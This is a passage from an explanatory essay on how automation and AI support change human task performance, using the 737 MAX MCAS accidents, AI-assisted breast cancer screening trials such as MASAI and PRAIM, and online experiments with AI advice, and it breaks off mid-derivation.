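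How good did the pilots have to be? If $p_s$ is the chance per flight hour of a sensor failure that triggers MCAS, and $p_c$ is the chance that the crew then fails to recover, the chance of a crash is $p_s\,p_c$. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours. With KNKT's sensor estimate, this gives

$$p_c\le\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-6}}=\frac{1}{1{,}000}.$$

So crews would have had to succeed 999 times in 1,000. The standard analysis never produces this figure, because it leaves human error out of its probabilities even when the crew is the safeguard.

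### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and kept shaking for most of the flight. Within a minute, the crew also had messages that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The first officer asked air traffic control for the plane's altitude.

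About two minutes after take-off the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be partly extended again, which switched MCAS off because it works only with the flaps up. Neither pilot could have known this, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals and training. Boeing had argued that MCAS ran in the background and needed no new procedure, and the FAA had agreed. Nearly three minutes later the flaps were fully up again and MCAS resumed.

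By then the first officer was reading the wrong checklist. The captain had asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, which pilots must know by heart, and the first officer took almost four minutes to find the page. The checklist could hardly have helped. One step was to compare the airspeed indicators once the aircraft was stable and in trim, which MCAS kept preventing. The indicators also differed by about 15 knots, and under the checklist, only differences above 20 knots counted as unreliable. Meanwhile the controller, who had been told only of a "flight control problem", gave the crew eight heading changes.

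The captain countered 21 successive activations with the thumb switch and kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning that he had been trimming against something for more than five minutes. The trim setting was 5.4 units shortly after the handover, and lower numbers mean more nose-down:

| Seconds after 6:31 a.m. | Stabiliser movement | Trim afterwards | Pull on the column |
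|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS, down for 8 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 8 | First officer, up for 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 15 | MCAS, down for 3 seconds, then first officer, up for 1 second | 2.9 | 29 kg |
| 19 | First officer, up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 27 | MCAS, down for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 36 | First officer, up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 43 | MCAS, down for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 42 kg |
| 54 | The recording ends | | |

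The pilots did react within 3 seconds in one sense, since KNKT found that the captain pulled back on the column less than 2 seconds after the first activation began. But he used the thumb switch only after that activation had ended, and neither pilot identified a runaway stabiliser.

KNKT gives several reasons why that was hard to do. A runaway stabiliser normally moves continuously, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed, and paused before starting again. The noise of the shaking control column may have masked the sound of the trim wheel. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped electric nose-down trim, but on the MAX Boeing had to disable this function while MCAS was operating. The crew should also have seen an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator that Lion Air had not bought.

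### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second accident crew had more information than the first. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to warn pilots that a bad angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim, and to instruct them to move the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, the reading from the captain's angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the first officer's. The control column shook, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. After the flaps came up, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for 9 seconds, and the captain reversed only part of that movement. After MCAS activated a second time, the crew discussed the stabilizer trim cutout switches and used them.

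This was the right diagnosis, but the stabiliser was still well out of trim, and the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, they tried to trim by hand, but it didn't work. The engines were still at their take-off setting, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* links this to why the nose-down movement became harder to oppose. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, so someone had probably turned the switches back on. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

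### The crew that coped

The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same fault the evening before its crash, on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. As soon as the column started shaking, the captain handed control to the first officer, compared the instruments and found that his own were wrong. A third pilot, an off-duty first officer in the spare cockpit seat, warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic movements, the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain concluded that the stabiliser was running away and switched off its motor. A few minutes later he turned the motor back on, but the problem returned almost at once, and he turned it off for good. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand, with the column shaking for 96 minutes.

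The captain improvised by adapting a checklist to a failure that didn't match its description, then running a small experiment to check his diagnosis. This still took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, more than 70 times the assumed 3 seconds, and spanned 12 activations.

| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air, 29 October | Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Motor off after 3 min 40 s | Over nine minutes from first activation to crash; motor never off | Motor off after the second activation; flight lasted about six minutes |
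| Information | An engineer had told the captain about the replaced sensor; nothing about MCAS | No recorded discussion of earlier faults; nothing about MCAS | Revised procedure in the manual for four months |
| Practice | None with MCAS | None with MCAS | The order revised the manual but required no simulator session |
| People in the cockpit | Three pilots | Two pilots, later joined by a flight attendant | Two pilots |

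The accident crew of 29 October had more than twice as long as the earlier crew needed, so lack of time alone doesn't explain the difference. The earlier captain knew the sensor was suspect, and he had someone else flying while he looked for the cause. On the accident flight, one pilot was busy holding the aircraft level and the other was busy with the radio and the checklist, so nobody was free to watch the trim wheel.

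The comparison is informative but uncontrolled. The aircraft and the fault were the same, but the people were different, and the first officer on the accident flight had a record of trouble with aircraft handling and with finding the right checklist. Still, three flights are enough to reject the assumption that crews in general recover 999 times in 1,000. If that were true, the chance that two or more of the first three crews would fail would be about three in a million.

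Pilots have dealt with emergencies at least as strange as the MAX failures. In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (2023), Chandra, Sparko and Kendra compared the two MAX accidents with three flights that ended better. On one, Qantas 72 in 2008, false angle-of-attack data made an Airbus's computers pitch the nose down twice. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, so the crew had height to lose and time to think. The crew of US Airways 1549, which came down in the Hudson River in 2009, had less than four minutes, but it was obvious that both engines had failed. The MAX crews were flying low and also had to work out what was wrong.

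Chandra and colleagues concluded that experience helped crews manage the situation and that time pressure and workload could harm their response, though they describe their observations as somewhat speculative. Because the FAA had picked the five accidents as examples, these cases can suggest what matters but can't show how often pilots in general succeed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about industrial process control. Her argument has three premises:

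1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which includes watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong. At that moment they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload than usual.
3. Skills fade without use, both in controlling the process by hand and in working out what is wrong with it, and automation removes the daily practice.

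The operators of the most reliable systems are therefore the least prepared for a failure. Bainbridge concluded that such systems may need the most investment in training, which is ironic if the owner automated to depend less on people.

The first premise fits the 737 MAX in one respect. Boeing left the pilots to deal with a false activation of MCAS but never designed that task, much as the builders of Woods's imaginary consultant left the user to catch bad answers. But Bainbridge's operator watches a machine that controls the process, whereas MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand. The pilots mainly had to stop MCAS from taking control from them, rather than take over from it. Because they were flying by hand, the degree-of-automation trade-off, in which operators of highly automated systems lose track of what is happening, also explains little here.

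The second premise fits this case very well. The failure that triggered MCAS also shook the control column, corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays and set off several alerts, so the workload rose just as the crew needed to think. Fitts's group warned in 1951 that a controller can't decide sensibly in an emergency without already understanding the situation. These pilots were given a false picture of their situation from the start.

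On the third premise, the pilots had never learned to recognise an MCAS failure, whereas Bainbridge described skills that fade. KNKT found that pilots moving to the MAX did not practise the runaway stabiliser procedure again, and nobody had taught the Lion Air crews that MCAS existed. This lack of preparation is more basic than the one Bainbridge described, and easier to fix.

### Hands and heads

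In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested whether flying skills fade. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use. They graded the flying and asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about.

The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

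This supports half of Bainbridge's third premise and counts against the other half. But Casner and colleagues did not follow the same pilots over years of automated flying, so the weak skills may never have been strong. The link with wandering thoughts is also a correlation. Automation may have let attention drift, or pilots who were worse at these tasks may have been less interested in following them.

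The Lion Air captain's performance closely matches this result. He flew accurately while countering more than 20 activations of MCAS, but did not work out what was causing the problem. The first officer's performance doesn't match, since his trimming was inadequate from the first activation he faced. KNKT connects this with his training record, but he also took over an aircraft whose behaviour nobody had explained to him, so his last minute of flying is poor evidence about his hand-flying in general.

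An earlier experiment bears more directly on task design because it tested the same pilots in different circumstances. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) presented 18 airline pilots with three emergencies that they were required to practise regularly. When an emergency occurred as it did in training, the pilots responded correctly and in similar ways. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Ordinary training had taught them how to carry out a response but not how to recognise when that response was needed. Boeing's simulator test had the same weakness, because it presented the stabiliser movement without the confusion that would surround it on a real flight.

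### Other explanations

The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement, fitted in Denpasar the day before the crash. The engineer said it had passed its installation test, but the photographs he offered as proof showed a different aircraft. When investigators deliberately fitted a misaligned sensor, the test detected the misalignment. The captain who flew the aircraft that evening didn't report the shaking column or his use of the cutout switches, so the next crew didn't know what had worked. Without these lapses, the Lion Air crash would probably not have happened. But they don't explain the Ethiopian crash, in which the sensor worked normally until shortly after take-off.

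Ethiopia's final report gives the repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS as the most probable cause, according to AeroInside's summary, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report* says that the NTSB and its French counterpart both objected that the Ethiopian investigators had not analysed the crew's performance enough. The objection is fair, because a crew that had reduced thrust and trimmed fully before using the cutout switches would have had a better chance. But the certification argument was supposed to hold for ordinary crews under pressure, including those who forget to reduce thrust.

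Airbus had launched a more efficient rival to the 737, and airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing pilots could fly with little extra training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) discusses this competitive pressure at length in its history of the programme. The pressure probably helps to explain why Boeing told pilots so little. If so, it worked partly through task design, since the information a pilot receives is part of the task.

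Engineering error is the simplest and strongest explanation for the two accidents. Comparing the two sensors' readings would have prevented both, however well or badly Boeing had designed the pilots' role.

Task design explains why the pilots were such a weak safeguard, but it was not the root cause. The assumption about pilots was also part of the reason the engineering error got through certification. If Boeing had rated the failure as hazardous, it would have had to analyse the single sensor much more rigorously. The case doesn't show that a better-designed task would have saved either flight. The Ethiopian crew crashed even though they had been told what to do and did most of it.

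### The redesign and the rules since

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. After KNKT published its findings, Boeing said that the redesigned MCAS turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that pilots can't override it with the column. The first change makes the failure much rarer. The other two make the pilot's task easier, because pulling on the column, which the Lion Air captain did within 2 seconds, is now enough to keep control. Boeing also added MCAS to the manuals, and the FAA required simulator training before pilots could fly the aircraft again.

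The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, all about certification in general or the assumptions behind it. It said that a manufacturer that assumes pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a failure should have to consider every alert that could accompany that failure. The FAA should develop proper methods for testing such assumptions and write those methods into its rules. The NTSB noted that a joint FAA and industry study had already called for better methods in 2002. It also recommended that aircraft help crews see which of several alerts to deal with first.

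Congress adopted part of this in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act directed the FAA to require manufacturers that significantly change an existing airliner to assess failures using "realistic pilot response times" and to show the FAA the assumptions behind the assessment. It also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after 2022 without an alerting system that helps crews set priorities. Congress later exempted the last two MAX models from the alerting requirement. In return, it required the MAX fleet to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Silencing the warning would have stopped the shaking that both accident crews had to work through.

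In August 2024 the FAA revised its system safety rule for large airliners, mainly to deal more consistently with combinations of failures and with hidden faults. Manufacturers may still count on pilots to correct a failure, but must still design warnings and controls to minimise crew errors.

The 2020 law doesn't define a realistic response time, and the times from the MCAS flights vary widely depending on which response an assessor measures. The Lion Air captain took less than 2 seconds to pull on the column, but the only crew to identify the fault and survive took 220 seconds to switch off the motor.

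## Breast screening with prompts and with sorting

The Lion Air pilots had never practised with a faulty MCAS, but a radiologist who reads screening mammograms (breast X-rays) may use the same software on thousands of cases a year. Most women who are screened have no symptoms, and radiologists recall those who need further tests. About 5 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, so cancers are even rarer than the weapons in the luggage experiments. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each examination, whereas American clinics usually have one.

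From 1998, American clinics used programs that marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. More recently, a Swedish trial used software both to mark suspicious spots and to sort the examinations, so that two radiologists read those most likely to show cancer and one read the rest. The American programs brought no measurable benefit in ordinary practice, while the Swedish trial had good results. Whether how the work was arranged explains the difference is less clear.

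### Marks on every image

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches a mammogram for features such as small calcium deposits and dense areas, and marks them for a second look by the radiologist, who decides whether any need further tests. By 2008, American radiologists used CAD for 74% of the screening mammograms of women on Medicare, the public insurance for older people. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) puts the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

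On the most optimistic view they considered, CAD helps a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, but the radiologist also has to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. About 5 of those 1,000 women have cancer, so there are 400 to 800 false marks for every cancer present, and the radiologist would have found most of those cancers without CAD.

At seven American clinics that installed CAD between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that could easily have been chance. The clinics found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with CAD, almost the same as the 4.15 they found before.

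Applying the signal detection formulas from the luggage example to these figures gives a $d'$ of 2.15 before the clinics installed CAD and 2.13 afterwards, where $d'$ measures how well the reader tells cancer from healthy tissue. The criterion $c$ fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The radiologists therefore seem to have become more willing to recall women, but no better at identifying those with cancer.

A small experiment found the same pattern. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 selected cases, including 31 cancers that earlier screening had missed. With CAD, they caught 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy cases instead of 16.9%. These rates give a $d'$ of 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it, while $c$ fell from 0.71 to 0.45, so judging CAD by sensitivity alone would make it look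 more helpful than it was.

Lehman and colleagues had far more data, with 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009 read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the result.

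CAD may even have done harm. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with it and some without, and their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Because the same radiologists worked both ways, this comes close to changing only the task. But the comparison wasn't randomized, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution because the finding comes from a subgroup. They cite a plausible mechanism from another experiment, in which radiologists were less likely to report a visible lump if CAD had failed to mark it. Even when a program marks almost everything, radiologists can be wrongly reassured about the few places it leaves unmarked.

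### Sorting in the MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI-supported group worked:

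1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it to put roughly a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score in the worklist before opening the case.
4. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots. It hid these marks at first, and radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of their own reading.
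5. The software flagged about the top 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false.

The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, so the groups did not differ systematically in the skill of their readers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. The results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts behind the rates.

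| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. It had 83 more recalls, and 76 of those were cancers. The signal detection measure $d'$ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0, so this arrangement improved discrimination, unlike the older marks.

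Despite the instruction, radiologists still did a lot of filtering and recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the software had flagged as extra high risk. The trial shows that one or two radiologists with this software did better than two without it, but it can't show synergy because it had no group in which the software decided alone.

### What non-inferiority establishes

The researchers designed the trial mainly to rule out harm. They chose a margin of 20% in advance, so AI-supported screening would count as non-inferior if the data excluded an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of standard reading. The ratio of the two rates was

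$$\frac{1.55}{1.76}=0.88,\qquad 95\%\ \text{confidence interval } 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18.$$

The upper end of the interval is just below 1.20, so the trial passed. It is reasonable to conclude that this way of working does not increase interval cancers by more than a fifth, or about 35 extra cases per 100,000 women screened.

The trial does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and the test for a difference gave $p=0.41$. Lund University announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is correct as a count, but the difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported that AI had improved patients' outcomes for the first time, but the trial did not measure survival. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, more carefully called the interval cancer rate a good surrogate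 for breast cancer deaths.

The non-inferiority result also applies only to the arrangement as a whole. Single readers may have missed some cancers in the lower scores that a second reader would have caught, and the marks and second readings at score 10 may have made up for them in the total. The trial also tested only one AI system on one type of machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*.

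The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant ($p=0.031$), but it needs some care too. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

$$\frac{338}{338+82}=80.5\%,\qquad \frac{262}{262+93}=73.8\%.$$

Any extra cancer found at screening raises this figure, including one that would never have harmed the woman. The AI-supported group found 76 more cancers but had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, some might never have caused harm, and some of the gap may be chance. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest-grade growths confined to the milk ducts. Harmless cancers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap. Lång's team plans to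 look at the next screening round, which should help to show what does explain it.

### How sorting could change the reader's work

Standard double reading would have required about 53,000 second readings in the AI-supported group, one for each woman. With sorting, second readings went to the 3,800 examinations that scored 10, or 7.2% of the total, and to the few hundred that the software failed to score. The trial measured this saving directly, but it did not measure what the second readings at score 10 achieved, because no group had those examinations read only once.

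Sorting also changes how common cancer is in each pile. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers a score of 10, the top score. If those shares held in the trial, about 330 of the AI-supported group's 420 cancers were among the 3,800 examinations with the top score, or roughly 87 per 1,000. The other 49,000 examinations would have contained about 90 cancers, fewer than 2 per 1,000. These figures are estimates, but moderate errors in the shares would still leave a large gap.

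The radiologist knew roughly which risk group a case came from before looking at it. Hernström and colleagues intended this, and called it "a beneficial bias". Expecting very little cancer should lead to fewer false alarms, and expecting a good deal of it should lead to fewer misses. People's usual reluctance to report rare targets would then do some good in the low-risk group, because the software would have moved most of the cancers out of it.

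The formula for the best threshold gives an idea of how far a reader ought to shift. There are about 552 healthy women for every cancer in the low pile and 10.5 in the high one. With the same costs for errors in both piles and a $d'$ of 2.8,

$$c^{*}_{\text{low}}-c^{*}_{\text{high}}=\frac{1}{2.8}\,\ln\frac{552}{10.5}\approx 1.4.$$

That shift is bigger than the one that made the luggage screener miss so many weapons. This assumes that radiologists discriminate equally well in both piles, which is as doubtful here as it was for the filtered luggage.

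We don't yet know whether the radiologists in MASAI shifted at all. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is now running the same software on the control group's images. The team can then compare how radiologists in both groups did on low-risk and high-risk examinations. The most informative comparison would be between the first radiologist's decisions at scores 1 to 7, where the software shows no marks. At those scores, the two groups differed only in what the radiologist knew about the score and about whether anyone else would read the case.

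### The software improved too

MASAI's success doesn't prove that sorting is a better design than marking, because the newer software is also far more accurate. In the experiment with 120 cases, the older CAD marked the right place in 16 of the 31 missed cancers (52%), but it also marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases, so nobody could have usefully sorted women by whether it had marked their images. MASAI's software gives its top score to 45% of interval cancers but only about 7% of all examinations.

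Modern systems working alone can also compete with radiologists. According to *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, one such system outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The software alone caught 54.1% of cancers with a specificity of 94.3%, while the first human reader caught 43.7% with a specificity of 95.2%. Better software could therefore account for much of MASAI's gain in detection, even if the way the work was arranged contributed nothing.

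A Spanish study discussed by Hernström and colleagues makes this more plausible. Two radiologists read every examination with AI support, apparently from the same brand of software, with no cut in the number of readings. Cancer detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women, an increase similar to MASAI's for women of the same age. The comparison group came from earlier years, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But it suggests that finding the extra cancers may not depend on sorting, and that the main benefit of sorting is saving so much reading without missing those cancers.

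Other programmes have used AI as a separate reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study did not see the AI results when they read the images. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI raised detection by about 4%, much less than in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that either the software or the way it was used could explain the difference, but these studies do not separate the two explanations.

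The MASAI trial also allows a comparison over time with the same software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a gain of about 20%. The gain over the whole trial was 29%, so it must have been around 60% among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI and come to trust it more as they received diagnoses for the women they had recalled. This feedback could well have helped. However, the late gain is based on only about 150 cancers, and a difference this large between the two periods could arise by chance perhaps one time in ten.

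### When the suggestion is wrong

Experiments can control for the quality of the software by choosing what radiologists see. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on the standard scale of suspicion, each with a suggested rating from a pretend AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

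| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions. Experience helped somewhat, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the experiment had no condition without suggestions, so some of those cases may have been hard anyway. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which probably made them more trusting.

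A later experiment, published in Radiology in July 2026, did include unaided reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that 10 readers read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they also made slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those images.

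On healthy images with false marks, the same readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. It would have fallen if they had simply obeyed the marks. They may have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, or the low scores beside some marks may have reassured them. In one healthy case with marks scoring 35 and 10 out of 100, six of the ten readers wanted a recall without AI, but only two did with it.

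Both experiments contained far more cancers or wrong suggestions than a screening clinic would see, so their figures do not apply directly to screening. The results are still a reason to hide the marks until the radiologist has looked at the image, as MASAI did. However, MASAI showed the overall score from the start, and a score of 2 for a woman with cancer might mislead a radiologist in much the same way as a missing mark.

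*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) comes closest to testing how expectation and AI output affect the same kind of reading. The researchers had three radiologists read 758 old mammograms as a team, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. Half the mammograms were from women with cancer, but nobody told the radiologists how many cancers there were. The decisions other radiologists had made at the original screening were still on record.

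| Reading | Cancers caught, of 379 | Healthy women passed, of 379 | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 373 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 307 | 255 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 284 | 326 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| AI alone | 261 | 364 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The study radiologists had a much lower threshold for recalling women than the original radiologists. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and adjusted unintentionally. That would support the idea behind MASAI's "beneficial bias", but these were different people, their decisions would not lead to real recalls, and they had no earlier images to compare. The missing images probably also explain why they were worse at distinguishing cancer from non-cancer.

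The effect of the AI is clearer, because the same radiologists worked with and without it. With the AI, their threshold moved towards the software's and their discrimination improved. They correctly cleared 71 more healthy women but caught 23 fewer cancers, because they missed 39 that they had caught before and caught only 16 that they had missed. They were more likely to abandon a correct suspicion when the visible signs were subtle. They made 562 correct decisions without the AI and 610 with it, while the AI alone made 625, so on this crude count there was augmentation but no synergy.

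Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish a shift in radiologists' threshold towards the machine's, which a programme might want, from the extra mistakes radiologists make when they follow wrong output. The same display can cause both. When a hospital that uses AI in this way chooses the software's threshold, it also partly chooses its radiologists' threshold.

### Alerts after the radiologist has decided

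In Germany's PRAIM study, the software gave its strongest prompt only after a radiologist had disagreed with it. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert, called the safety net, only if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The radiologist could then accept the alert or keep the original decision.

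Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software prepared 3,959 alerts. Radiologists had already spotted something in many of those cases, so they saw only 2,233. They accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. That is about 11 alerts for each cancer, compared with the thousands of marks per extra cancer for the older CAD. Better software made such a strict limit on alerts possible, but showing them only after a negative reading also removed nearly half of them. (Some of the 204 might have come to light anyway, because each woman had two readers.)

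The overall comparison is less certain, because radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for the examinations tagged as normal and their usual program for the rest, which left the control group with a disproportionate share of suspicious cases. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After adjusting for the readers and the tag, Eisemann and colleagues estimated 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with a similar recall rate. More than half of the estimated gain comes from the adjustment. Still, the safety net led to the detection of 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, so a gain of about that size is believable.

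PRAIM also gives a rare measure of what radiologists add when they read examinations that software has cleared. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. They recalled 1,905 women whose examinations were tagged as normal and found 20 cancers among them, or about 94 false alarms for every cancer, compared with about 6 in the AI group as a whole.

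Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the gain in detection would have dropped only slightly, from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the control group instead of 2.5% lower. For a programme short of radiologists, that is a strong argument for letting the software clear those women alone. But the calculation counts only the cancers that the radiologists found. The remaining two to three years of follow-up should reveal how many cancers in the tagged examinations both the software and the radiologists missed. A slower reader who did not know about the tag might have caught some of them.

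## Experiments with AI advice

In most of the breast screening studies, the software, the radiologists and the way of working changed together. Experiments with short on-screen tasks can hold more of this constant, including how often the AI is right. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) used the same interface, pool of online workers and AI accuracy for three tasks. People judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, said what satellite images showed, or identified birds. The review task had two possible answers, and the other two tasks had ten each.

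Each of the 225 participants did one task, which had 30 cases. A third of them worked alone, a third saw the AI's answer to each case, and a third saw its answer plus a warning on the types of case it often got wrong. The AI was a mock-up, so the experimenters could choose which cases it got wrong. It was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of the 10 difficult ones, such as telling apart two similar species of woodpecker. Its overall accuracy was therefore 73%, although the instructions gave it as 90%.

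| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Satellite images | About 90% | 73% | No significant change from the person alone |

In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues quote the figures for the review and bird tasks. Judging by the confidence intervals in the original paper, both joint scores come from participants who also saw the warnings. Showing participants the AI's answers without warnings did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

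With this help, people still did worse than the AI on the review task, but on the bird task they did better than either people or the AI alone. The interface was the same in both tasks, so it can't explain the difference.

### Settling disagreements

A simple model with two possible answers helps to explain it. Assume that the person keeps their answer when the AI agrees, so that advice can change the answer only when the two disagree. In each disagreement, exactly one of them is right. Let $x$ be the share of all cases that only the person gets right, and $y$ the share that only the AI gets right. Let $k$ be how often the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice, and $s$ how often they switch to right advice.

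If both are right in a share $b$ of cases, the person's accuracy is $b+x$, the AI's is $b+y$, and the joint accuracy is $b+xk+ys$. Subtracting gives

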